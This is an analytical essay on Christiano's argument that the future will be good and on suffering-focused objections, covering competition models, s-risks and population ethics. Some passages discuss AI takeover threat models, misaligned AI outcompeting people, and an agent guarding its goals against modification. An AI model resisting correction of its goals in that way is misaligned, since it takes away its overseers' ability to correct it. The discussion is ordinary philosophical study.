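# Paul Christiano's "Why might the future be good?" and the view that the future will be bad on balance

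## What the post argues and what it leaves out

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), published the short essay *Why might the future be good?* on 27 February 2013 on Rational Altruist, his blog at the time. He expects that most people who will ever exist will live in the very distant future, and he asks what would make their world good.

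People who want to help future generations often start by trying to prevent human extinction, so that there is time to solve other problems. This helps only if the future is worth having. A net-negative future is a long-run future in which the bad outweighs the good, so that an empty universe would have been better. Suppose humanity settles a thousand planets, each with a few billion contented people who live off factory farms holding many times as many animals, which are miserable from birth to slaughter. Many people would call that future net-negative, and if survival leads to it, then preventing extinction does harm. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that whether we expect the future to be good or bad on balance therefore bears on whether to work first against extinction or against vast suffering.

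Looking at the present does not settle whether the future will be good or bad on balance. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model that projects today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals across space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which makes small animals count for more. They base their conclusion that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on other arguments.

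### Two pictures of a good future

Christiano starts with two stories he often hears. In the first, people look after their own interests, bargain with one another and end up with a world that is pleasant to live in, without anyone having to aim at the general good. In the second, some future people are altruists with values broadly like Christiano's, and they use their influence to create a valuable world.

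The two stories imply different priorities for work today. Someone who believes the first will want society to keep running smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy. Believers in the second will try to change what future people value, strengthen those who already share the right values, and equip altruists for their projects. Christiano says that many of his disagreements with others over particulars seem to stem from this choice, and that people seldom discuss it seriously.

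He sides with the second story but does not adopt its priorities. He thinks altruists will gain influence anyway, so he worries less about winning converts than about preventing disruptions. He still sees some value in spreading altruism faster, mainly because that might make disruptions less likely. The second story is still discussed. For instance, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether humanity will deliberately steer towards a mostly great future.

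Christiano also posted *Why might the future be good?* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked why anyone should consider only why the future might be good, and not the alternatives. In his reply, Christiano compared his question to that of someone who wants more economic growth and so asks what drives it. He was looking for the main source of value in the future so that he could add to it, and he gave no estimate of how likely the future is to be bad.

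### The argument in numbered premises

Christiano does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into three:

1. Those who care about the far future gain influence over it.
2. Humanity's long-term values, after reflection and successful bargaining, are fairly close to Christiano's own.
3. Resources that people spend on purpose to make the world good create most of its value.

He concludes that the future will be much more altruistic than the present, and that avoiding disruption matters more than changing values.

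The first premise relies on selection for patience, the claim that over long periods competition favours agents who care about the far future, much as patient investors end up with most of the money. The premise doesn't specify what those agents want. A person who hopes to fill the universe with copies of himself also cares about the far future, so the premise alone gives no reason for optimism.

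Christiano's optimism comes from his second premise, which concerns people's reflected preferences, meaning what they would want after learning more and thinking for as long as they wished. He observes that people tend to be more public-spirited when reasoning about the distant future than about next week. Most people, he says, endorse their own reflected preferences and dislike attempts at lock-in, where one set of values controls the future and nobody can displace it. Special concern for one's family or nation seems to him a modest distortion of concern for everyone. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

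Christiano calls his case for the third premise "mostly vague hand-waving", but he gives two reasons. The first is that self-interested people are unlikely to create as many new people as they could, and he regards a large population as a huge source of value. The second is that self-interest would not ensure that the minds in each new generation enjoy their lives. He finds it implausible that some law of nature makes productive minds happy, so someone has to make sure that they are.

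Crawford reconstructs the argument with a different third premise, that the future will be good if people who care about the far future have most of the influence over it and share Christiano's values. The argument does need some such step to conclude that the future will be good, but Christiano's own premise is that most of whatever value the world contains comes from deliberate effort, which doesn't settle whether the future is good on balance. If altruists produced 90 of a future's 100 units of good, and other people's activities caused 150 units of suffering as a side effect, Christiano's premise would be true even though the balance would be minus 50.

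### Happiness, emptiness and agony

Christiano describes his values as roughly aggregative, meaning that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. This doesn't determine how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, which he never discusses.

Whether a future is net-negative depends partly on how much weight a person gives to suffering. If H is the happiness in a future, S the suffering, and w that weight, the future's value is H − wS. A future with fifty times as much happiness as suffering is then very good if w = 1 but net-negative if w = 100, so two people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether it is net-negative. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it, in which case no amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering. Someone who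 would refuse to bring a million delighted people into existence if one more had to live in constant torture holds such a view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that on very strong views of this kind, space settlement may look undesirable even if the ratio of good to bad becomes far better than today's, because more beings would still mean more suffering in absolute terms.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano mostly considers failures near the zero point of this scale, and he does not consider a world of agony. He mentions a barren universe, a future in which almost all resources support automation that experiences nothing, and a world of minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Those minds may well be miserable, but he describes their experience only as lacking joy.

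Brian Tomasik wrote the first version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) fourteen months before Christiano's post, and he has revised it several times since. He describes settlers who carry wild animals to other planets, and scientists who simulate huge numbers of creatures that can feel pain. His third case, "suffering subroutines", also involves no villain. These are parts of large AI systems that resemble a brain's pain mechanisms closely enough to suffer, and people might use them widely because they are profitable. Tomasik puts the chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 percent. That estimate leaves out happiness, so it is not the chance that the future will be bad on balance, and Christiano could accept it without giving up any of his premises.

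Such dangers are usually called s-risks, or suffering risks, meaning risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. One example in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* is factory farming that has grown to feed a population of cosmic size. A future can contain suffering on this scale without being bad on balance. A civilization with trillions of trillions of happy members might contain more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be well worth having, at least for someone whose w is close to 1. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it does not know how likely s-risks are, and that much depends on the definition. It thinks some future suffering is very likely, possibly on a far larger scale than Earth has seen, if only because there may be many more individuals.

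### Median and expected value

Christiano calls the more altruistic future his "median expectation". The median is the outcome with half the probability on either side of it, while the expected value is the sum of every outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The two can have opposite signs. If a future has a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of being worth minus 200, its median value is 1 and its expected value is about minus 1. Christiano's median is also a forecast of how altruistic the future will be, which is different from how good it will be.

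The forecast is also less confident than it may sound. Another LessWrong reader listed assumptions Christiano had left unstated, including that humans will pass their altruistic values on to the machine systems that come to matter. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He expected humanity to handle it, but explained that by "expect" he meant a probability above 50 percent, not 90 percent. His worry has since grown. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk that rapid AI progress will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

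The gap between median and expected future suffering depends on how far the bad tail stretches. Tobias Baumann, in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), asks what share of expected suffering falls in the worst 1, 5 or 10 percent of outcomes. He finds it plausible to treat the amount of future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value. Multiplying such factors yields a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very large values, and the share depends on the distribution's spread, σ. If σ is 1, expected suffering is about 1.6 times the median, and the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for about 9 percent of it. If σ is 2, expected suffering is about 7.4 times the median, and the worst 1 percent account for about 37 percent.

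Baumann does not give a value for σ. He finds only moderate support for concentrating on the worst cases in the examples of wars, natural disasters and crime, and he would devote a significant part of the available effort to those cases and the rest elsewhere. A long tail also need not consist of only a few scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* makes this point with a comparison to language. Half of the Brown Corpus, a large sample of American English, is made up of just 135 words, but 135 separate sources of suffering would be a great many to guard against. So the case against relying on a median does not depend on a handful of freak disasters accounting for nearly all the expected suffering.

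### The missing fourth premise

To get from Christiano's three premises to a future that is good on balance, one has to add another:

4. Future agents do little great harm, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Baumann divides s-risks into three kinds: agential, where someone inflicts suffering intentionally; incidental, where suffering is a by-product; and natural, where it arises without any agent. The fourth premise covers the first two. Natural suffering that would occur whether or not we survive is no argument against our survival, but it becomes incidental if settlers carry it to a new planet.

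Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a future deliberately devoted to suffering is unlikely. Future agents might hold parallel values, which agree with ours; orthogonal values, which are indifferent to what we care about; or anti-parallel values, which favor exactly what we find bad. Very few of the many possible values are the exact reverse of ours, so agents who drift away from our values will probably end up indifferent to them. This does not rule out cruelty for strategic reasons, such as carrying out a threat.

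Agents who are indifferent to suffering can still cause it as a side effect. People built factory farms to get meat, not to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh the good that future agents intend, and they claim only that the intended good could plausibly be greater.

Christiano might answer that people with values close to his own would not tolerate suffering on that scale. This is a fair reply where such people are in charge. But he also holds that altruists create most of the value even if they direct only a small part of the world's resources. In that case, other people direct most of the resources and presumably cause most of the side effects.

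He has a better defence in the reasoning behind his third premise. If large amounts of happiness arise only when somebody aims at them, the same may be true of large amounts of suffering, and resources used for other purposes would produce little of either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related point: minds designed to feel bliss or agony would produce far more welfare, good or bad, per unit of resources than minds built to do a job. The dispute then depends on how many working minds there will be and how they fare when nobody cares about their welfare. Factory farming is a problem for this defence, because indifference there was enough to produce suffering on an enormous scale.

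## Will people who care about the far future come to control it?

The first premise of Christiano's argument is selection for patience. This is why he disagrees with the talk he often hears of society sliding towards cutthroat competition and the end of empathy. On that view, evolution rewards selfishness, and altruism survives only because people are bad at faking it.

### How patience could win

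Christiano writes in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection selects for patience. Suppose Ann wants to fill the universe with happy people, and Bob wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Ann uses all her resources to make people happy today, Bob will outgrow her and decide what happens to the rest of the universe. She does better to gather and defend resources, perhaps join with others to stop Bob's expansion, and make people happy later. Bob has the same reasons to survive and gather resources, so the two behave alike while they compete, and neither set of values has an advantage. Dan, who only wants a pleasant week, uses up what he has and falls behind them both.

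History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals don't reason backwards from a distant goal. They follow short-term drives, so those whose drives lead directly to food and offspring multiply. Organisations have a similar problem. A company that values growth for its own sake grows aggressively, while one that needs growth only as a means finds it hard to expand without compromising its values.

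The second reason is that values are hard to pass on accurately. Parents cannot choose what their children will care about. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, who slowly pull its aims back towards those of the population they come from.

Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles. A system that plans far ahead can expand because expansion serves its goal, even if it doesn't value expansion in itself. If it designs its own successors, it can give them the same goal. Christiano thinks this control over the next generation's values is perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring.

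Besides patient investors, Christiano gives examples from population and government. People who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. And people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape that government rather than to win victories today.

Patient investors could come to own most wealth fairly quickly. Suppose that all investors earn 5 percent a year. Patient investors start with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while the others spend so much of their returns that their wealth grows by only 1 percent a year. The patient investors would own about a third of all wealth after 100 years and 96 percent after 200.

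This assumes that nobody taxes or seizes the growing fortune. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* discusses Christiano's later argument, from 2014, about how owners of capital might keep their share of influence. Christiano grants that people would probably break up a large, long-lived investment fund to benefit those alive at the time. He thinks this might change once machine intelligences have equal political representation, since a group's values would then have votes behind them as well as money. Tomasik replies that coalitions will still take from others when they can, and that states often band together against a power that looks likely to dominate. Patient people could therefore become a target just because their share was growing.

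### Can altruists copy their rivals?

Ann's plan works only if she can do whatever Bob does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz support Christiano with a point Carl Shulman made in 2012, that agents who want to create value would be only very slightly worse at expanding through space than agents who want nothing but expansion.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can send out self-replicating probes just as the Locusts do, and start creating happy people once the probes have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Until then, the probes only have to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the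 Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

In an endless universe, even this lag would eventually let the Locusts surround them. But the expansion of our universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race to colonize them ends before the lag matters. Digital probes can also check their instructions against spare copies, which makes mutation much rarer than in living things.

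Christiano later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an AI system with alien goals has a good strategy for gaining influence, people can use the same strategy for their own goals. People who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should then expect to end up with about 99 percent. He also discusses ways the assumption could fail.

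One possible failure concerns Locusts who are willing to waste what they conquer. Suppose that burning up a galaxy makes the next wave of probes 1 percent faster. The Eudaimonians would usually refuse to burn it, because they want to use it, but the Locusts would go ahead. The two sides could not agree to slow down either, because Locusts have no use for an unburned galaxy. Someone who wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would accept such a deal, since he needs the matter too. How much the Eudaimonians would lose depends on how much speed the burning adds and whether they can defend the galaxies they already hold, and both are unknown.

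Altruists may also be reluctant to copy some of their rivals' strategies. If the most productive workforce consists of minds that suffer, a rival who doesn't care about suffering can use it, while altruists must either accept the suffering or fall behind.

Some of what we value survives competition. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) expects powerful agents to keep helping one another because cooperation makes them more successful. He is much less sure that compassion will survive for the powerless, such as animals, who have nothing to offer in return. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a December 2025 workshop talk, also starts from the question of which human values could survive among many competing AI systems.

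### Crawford's model

Crawford turns the premise into a model of how groups grow. He divides people into longtermists, who care strongly about the future, and shorttermists, who don't. Aligned longtermists are longtermists who roughly share Christiano's values. At first he assumes that everybody has equal influence and nobody can lock in their values.

The model uses the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

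dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group propagates, whether through children or converts, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises as long as its rate is above the average.

With only two groups, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = Δf·x(1 − x), where x is the share of aligned longtermists and Δf is their rate minus that of the shorttermists. If Δf is constant, the solution is:

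x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)]·e^(Δf·t)

The left side is the odds that a randomly chosen person is an aligned longtermist, and these odds grow exponentially. Crawford starts the group at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. If its rate is 1.5 and the shorttermists' rate is 1, it reaches about 11 percent at t = 5 and 60 percent at t = 10, close to the 10 and 60 percent he reports.

His other example is wrong. He writes that a group with a rate of 1.1 reaches 5 percent within 7 units of time, but the equation gives 2 percent at t = 7 and 5 percent at about t = 16.5. To reach 5 percent by t = 7, the group would need a rate of about 1.24. If each unit is a decade, the group takes about 165 years to reach 5 percent instead of 70. It still takes over eventually, as it would with any constant advantage.

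Crawford then adds fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists or religious extremists, who also care about the far future but want things that Christiano would hate. They start at 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8, while aligned longtermists keep their rate of 1.5. Solving the equation for all three groups gives these shares:

| Time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
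| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The aligned group peaks at about 20 percent of the population around t = 8.4, when fanatics already make up half. By t = 20, its share has fallen almost to where it started. Someone who looked only at the first eight units of time would see steady growth and might be encouraged.

Crawford admits that a single fanatical group is unlikely to stay ahead forever, and he includes an example that favours Christiano. Ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5 percent of the population and take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. Aligned longtermists start with 5 percent and grow at a steady 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the longtermists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. After ten steps, aligned longtermists make up about 95 percent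 of the population.

The long-run average is therefore what matters, and Crawford doesn't think anyone can predict it. Impartial concern for others may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements have often spread quickly when people were afraid and wanted a strong group to belong to. He is just as uncertain when he assumes that some people have more influence than others. Aligned longtermists may gain influence through good judgment and a willingness to compromise, but fanatics may also gain it by seizing power and silencing opponents.

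The model takes these rates as given, so it cannot be used to test whether patience makes a group grow. But the fanatics in the table are also longtermists, so their victory would confirm Christiano's first premise even though he would find the resulting world terrible.

### Will goals last long enough?

Patience helps an agent get what it wants only if its successors still want the same thing. If Ann saves for a thousand years and her heirs then spend everything on palaces, saving has done no more for her goals than spending the money herself would have.

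The LessWrong reader who asked about Christiano's unstated assumptions named two besides the assumption that altruistic values will be passed on to machines. One is that people will soon build far-sighted systems whose values do not drift, before much more evolution takes place. The other is that these systems will defeat, or at least survive alongside, short-sighted competitors whose values drift.

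Christiano was cautiously optimistic about the transition to machine intelligence, mainly because he believed that everyone wants the same outcome and that nobody yet understood the obstacles well enough to call them insurmountable. He worried less about short-sighted competitors, because he thought a competitor who cannot reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the stable systems people manage to build in time may be too inefficient to survive. This is a serious worry, because an irreversible victory may not take long, and a patient agent who is still preparing for the next millennium would lose.

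There are good reasons to expect advanced agents to protect their goals. Tomasik cites an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a book-loving agent would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from making it enjoy burning books, because its future self would destroy what it now loves. Once someone achieves stability, it also tends to last, just as a golf ball that rolls around long enough may drop into a hole and stay there.

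Preserving an AI's goals may be very hard, however. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that an AI system might modify itself a billion times, with an independent chance of error each time. Even if each change had only a one in a hundred million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance of making all of them safely would be about 1 in 22,000. Yudkowsky proposes that the system prove each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that this is feasible for systems that learn in ways that are hard to interpret, and he adds that competition may push developers to upgrade quickly and accept less reliable goals.

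He also notes that software makes goals easier to edit. Human brains are similar and evolve slowly, which helps explain why some values appear in every culture. Machines don't have this constraint, so the technology that could let Ann copy her values perfectly could also make values change much faster than before.

History gives little reason to expect that people who care about the far future will control it. In *Do We Rule Our Fate?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that the conscious preferences of early primates and organisations had little influence on what their successors became, and he asks why ours should have so much more. If the economy kept growing at 4 percent a year, it would be 300 million times larger in 500 years, which leaves a lot of room for change.

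Christiano reasonably answers that no primate could write its goals into its descendants. The history of creatures who lacked this ability is weak evidence about creatures who have it. But this answer applies only once the ability exists and works. Tomasik finds it plausible that values will drift a great deal before then, and that the goals some future civilization finally preserves will be almost completely alien to us.

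### Other agents can be patient too

Selection for patience favours Ann, but it equally favours an AI system with a billion-year plan for making paperclips, or a sadist who will wait a thousand years for more victims. One reply is that people who worry about the distant future today are often altruists, such as climate activists, and that selfish people have less reason to plan beyond their own deaths. But this may not hold for machines or for future humans. Tomasik points out that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about what happens millions of years from now.

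Tomasik also doubts that looking a million years ahead helps much against rivals who plan well over shorter periods. Corporations and wealthy people already strongly influence governments, and he doesn't see how concern for the very distant future would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI proves decisive, rich egoists will invest in it too. He expects altruism to survive as a minority value, with a balance between altruists and egoists that might resemble the one among today's elites.

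The investment example partly answers this. A corporation that pays its owners enough to live in luxury saves less than a fund that reinvests everything, and even a small difference compounds over centuries. But the fund gains this advantage only if it has centuries to grow and its property stays safe throughout. If a few decades of AI development determine who holds power, skill at ordinary planning will probably matter more than concern for the far future.

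Concern for the future can even be a handicap. Crawford argues that aligned longtermists have more reason than others to hesitate before acting drastically. They take the stakes seriously, know their actions may backfire, and suspect their values would change on reflection. Shorttermists have fewer such worries and can still change the future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he considers a shorttermist and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

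Later generations can reverse many such decisions, so a careless ruler doesn't refute a claim about who will have influence in a thousand years. The objection is much stronger when a decision is permanent. A dictator who used AI to lock in his own rule could shape the far future without caring about it, while more careful people were still thinking about what to do.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Tomasik has a simpler doubt. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that future agents will probably have better tools for shaping the world to their preferences, and better ways to settle disagreements and reach compromises. Such tools would help altruists, but they would help everyone else too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents could have anywhere from no concern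 for others to more than people have today, and that a considerable amount is quite likely.

They also question whether competition will continue. If it threatened to destroy everything people value, future generations might coordinate to stop it, for instance by forming a single world government. This could protect altruists from more ruthless rivals, but it would end the process by which patient agents gain influence. The future would then depend on the values of those who held power when the government formed, and they might have gained that power through patience, ruthlessness or luck.

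## Would their values make the future good on balance?

If Christiano is right that people who care about the far future will come to control it, whether they make it good depends on what they want. He expects a mixture of humanity's long-term interests, after successful bargaining, to be "only modestly" worse than his own values, by a factor of perhaps 10 and probably not 1,000.

If a future run entirely on Christiano's values would be worth 1,000 units to him, the bargained future would be worth perhaps 100, and probably more than 1. Dividing a positive number by 10 or 1,000 never makes it negative, so this kind of estimate can't describe a future worth minus 300. The estimate therefore assumes that the future is good on balance, and concerns only how much of the possible good we would lose.

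### Why he trusts other people's values

Christiano accepts that all his values are accidents of some kind. But he would rather keep values that come from human biology than values that come from his childhood, and he cares least about those that depend on his current blood sugar. Other people share his biology, so they probably share the values he most wants to keep. He also feels strongly about reciprocity, so he wants his peers to get some of what they value.

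Reciprocity of this kind helps only those who can take part in the bargain. Two slave owners who respect each other's wishes may reach a deal that suits them both but does nothing for the people they own.

The factor of 10 also depends on how unusual one's ideal is. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines someone who wants to fill the universe with utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this idea pointless or horrifying. If its supporters make up 10 percent of those competing to shape the future and get a matching share of the resources, the future is worth about a tenth of their ideal, as in Christiano's estimate. But if they make up only one in 100,000, and value everyone else's projects at one ten-thousandth of utilitronium, the future is worth about 1/9,000 of their ideal. Tomasik guesses that supporters would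 be fewer than 10 percent even among rational post-humans.

He concluded that people with rare values should usually spread them instead of working to prevent extinction. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, replied that altruists probably shouldn't aim to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals or God. He thought the result would not be particularly desirable even if they could do it.

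He argues in part that advocacy is often zero-sum. If one group spreads its values and its rivals respond by spreading theirs, both may end up where they started, but with less money. Tomasik resisted this argument at first but came to agree that compromise has more strategic value than he had realized. He still thinks people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about.

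Christiano has also estimated that convincing another 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 percent better through its effect on far-future values. This is surprisingly low if the bargained future is worth a tenth as much as his ideal, say 100 rather than 1,000. Moving a tenth of all influence to his side would then raise the future's value from 100 to about 190, assuming that value rises in proportion to influence. To get a gain below 1 percent, he has to think that persuading people today barely changes what they or their successors would want after reflection.

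In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann doubts that advocacy is usually zero-sum, because altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimize total welfare, and turning an egoist into an altruist does little harm to altruists with different values. This weakens Christiano's case against advocacy but supports his case for optimism.

### Few people want harm for its own sake

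Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the strongest later version of that case. They argue that future values may well match the preferences we would have on reflection or be unrelated to them, but that few will oppose them. They start with agents who care about moral reflection, who would have more time to think than we do, better science and philosophy, and perhaps machines that let them feel what another creature feels. If we trust the views we would reach under these conditions, we should expect to agree with these agents at least partly.

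The values of agents who don't care about reflection may drift, but more likely toward indifference than toward the opposite of our values. Sadism and hatred exist today, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of what people want for others is good. In one rough estimate, they assume future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones.

Powerful agents will probably live well, since they can look after themselves and will have learned to cooperate if they settle space. The welfare of beings without power is harder to predict, and there may be far more of them. They could include insects released to make a planet habitable, or digital minds used for work, experiments or entertainment. If the owners of digital minds don't care about them, their welfare depends on how such minds feel by default. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals,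 but the designers of digital minds would not face the same pressure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that designers with even a little concern would probably give these minds good lives.

They concede that harmful side effects could outweigh this good, and in factory farming those effects are already large. Farmed land animals outnumber people by three or four to one, farmed fish outnumber people by about thirteen to one, and 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms.

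Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, finds that factory farming can support either side. People didn't set out to hurt animals, which suggests their intentions are mostly good. But they could end the practice and choose not to, so the harm is arguably intentional. If the harm isn't intentional, good intentions matter less than optimists hope.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has negative expected value only on fairly strong suffering-focused views. Anthis is less hopeful, even though he gives a unit of suffering no more weight than a unit of happiness. He scored many arguments and added up the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. The scores are his own guesses, and he tells readers not to rely on them much.

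### How much good must altruists do?

Christiano thinks that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources. He argues that, by their own standards, altruists must do at least as much good with their resources as anyone else, since otherwise they could copy the others. To create most of the value with 1 percent, they would have to do more than 99 times as much good per unit of resources as others.

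A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what it would take for that good to outweigh the harm. Suppose altruists control a share s of all resources and produce k units of good with each unit. The remaining resources cause d units of harm per unit. With w again standing for the weight given to suffering, the future is good on balance when:

s·k > w·(1 − s)·d

If s is 1 percent and w is 1, k must be more than 99 times d. The table shows the multiple of d that k must exceed in other cases.

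| Altruists' share | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose altruists fill one of 100 inhabited star systems with 200 units of happiness, while each of the other 99 contains one unit of suffering. The total is 101 if a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness (w = 1), but −97 if it counts three times as much (w = 3). If no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, the altruists cannot make up for even one system that contains it, however productive they are.

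Nobody knows k or d. Minds built for bliss might easily produce hundreds of times as much welfare, per unit of resources, as mildly unhappy workers lose. The ratio would be much smaller if the workers were in agony.

Deliberate cruelty also needs to be rare. If altruists spend 40 times as much on creating bliss as sadists spend on creating agony, and both get equally intense results, the agony cancels out the bliss once w reaches 40. At a ratio of 10 to 1, this happens when w is 10. Even the altruists' spending may not all count as good from a suffering-focused view, because people who love life may try to help the universe by filling it with more creatures, some of whom will suffer terribly.

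### Can happiness make up for agony?

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described a problem for anyone who thinks that enough happiness can always outweigh suffering. One world could contain 10 billion people in bliss, each with a welfare of 100. A second could contain 20 billion people in torment, each at minus 100, along with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, each at 1. Once this population exceeds 3 trillion, the second world has the higher total welfare. Arrhenius called the claim that the second world is better the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because few people can believe it.

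Giving suffering extra weight doesn't solve the problem. If w is 10, the second world needs 21 trillion barely good lives instead of 3 trillion, but with enough of them it is still the better world. One way to avoid the conclusion is to hold that some suffering is so intense that no amount of happiness can make up for it. A future with astronomical numbers of happy people and a much smaller number in torment would then be bad on balance.

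Defenders of Christiano's position can reply that we are bad at imagining numbers as large as 3 trillion lives, so our sense that those lives don't matter enough may be unreliable. They can also cite Arrhenius's proof that several attractive principles for comparing populations contradict one another, which means every theory must violate at least one of them.

Intuitions in favour of life may be unreliable too. Evolution favours creatures who want to live whether or not their lives are good, and cultures that discouraged having children have mostly died out. It is also unpleasant to tell one's parents that they did harm by having a child. Anyone alive to reflect on these questions has probably inherited such biases. So future people could reach the values most of us would endorse after reflection and still create a future that is bad on balance from a suffering-focused view.

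This means that optimists can't treat agreement among the survivors as strong evidence that life is worth spreading. It doesn't prove the suffering-focused view, though, because a belief that helps us survive can also be true.

Another worry is that happiness may be harder to create than suffering. Many people think that a good life needs friendship, knowledge, freedom and real contact with the world, and would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experience they like. Suffering seems to need much less. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, while a world of intense physical pain would be terrible.

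If he is right, k may be small, because a good life requires many things at once, while d can be large even if people get only one thing wrong. This is less of a problem for Christiano than for people with more complicated ideals, since he mostly counts happy people. Optimists who want to fill the universe with simple bliss can also say that the difference in intensity between pleasure and pain comes from evolution, so a designer might create happiness as intense as the worst agony. Happiness would then take fewer resources to produce, but this wouldn't persuade someone who thinks happiness can never compensate for agony.

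### More minds, and lazier people

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik estimates a 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces. To support this, he compares ways settlers might relieve suffering with ways they might add to it. They might rescue wild animals on other planets, for example, but nobody has found any such animals, and settlers might instead spread Earth's wildlife to planets that have none. He also argues that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's light. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization that captured nearly all of it could support vastly more minds than Earth does. Even if settlers rescued every suffering animal on every planet they reached, total suffering would probably rise unless very few of the new minds suffered.

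The estimate leaves out happiness, though Tomasik grants that settling space would plausibly increase happiness too. Energy that supports a billion times as many minds can multiply both suffering and happiness.

Optimists argue that the future could be good even if people are no kinder than they are now. People usually cause suffering out of laziness rather than cruelty, because it is the easiest way to get something, and technology often provides an easier way. Trucks replaced horses and mules, and machines reduced the demand for slave labour in some industries. Meat grown from cells may one day cost less than meat from animals. Some shoppers already pay more for eggs from hens that live in better conditions, while hardly anyone pays extra to make hens suffer. As less harmful options become easier and cheaper, even people who care only a little may choose them.

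But technology can make the lazy option worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors because the birds needed sunlight to make vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them inside for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them closely together. In the future, a player who wants a realistic war game might find it easiest to fill it with characters who feel pain. The argument from laziness is strong only if suffering is inefficient, and nobody knows whether it will be for digital minds.

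### Will reflection bring people together?

Christiano expects people's values to be fairly similar after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect less agreement. People with different ideals agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about fulfilling people's desires both want to cure malaria. Once nobody is sick or poor, the first might want minds that feel endless bliss and desire almost nothing, which the second could find nearly worthless. Forethought compares this to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

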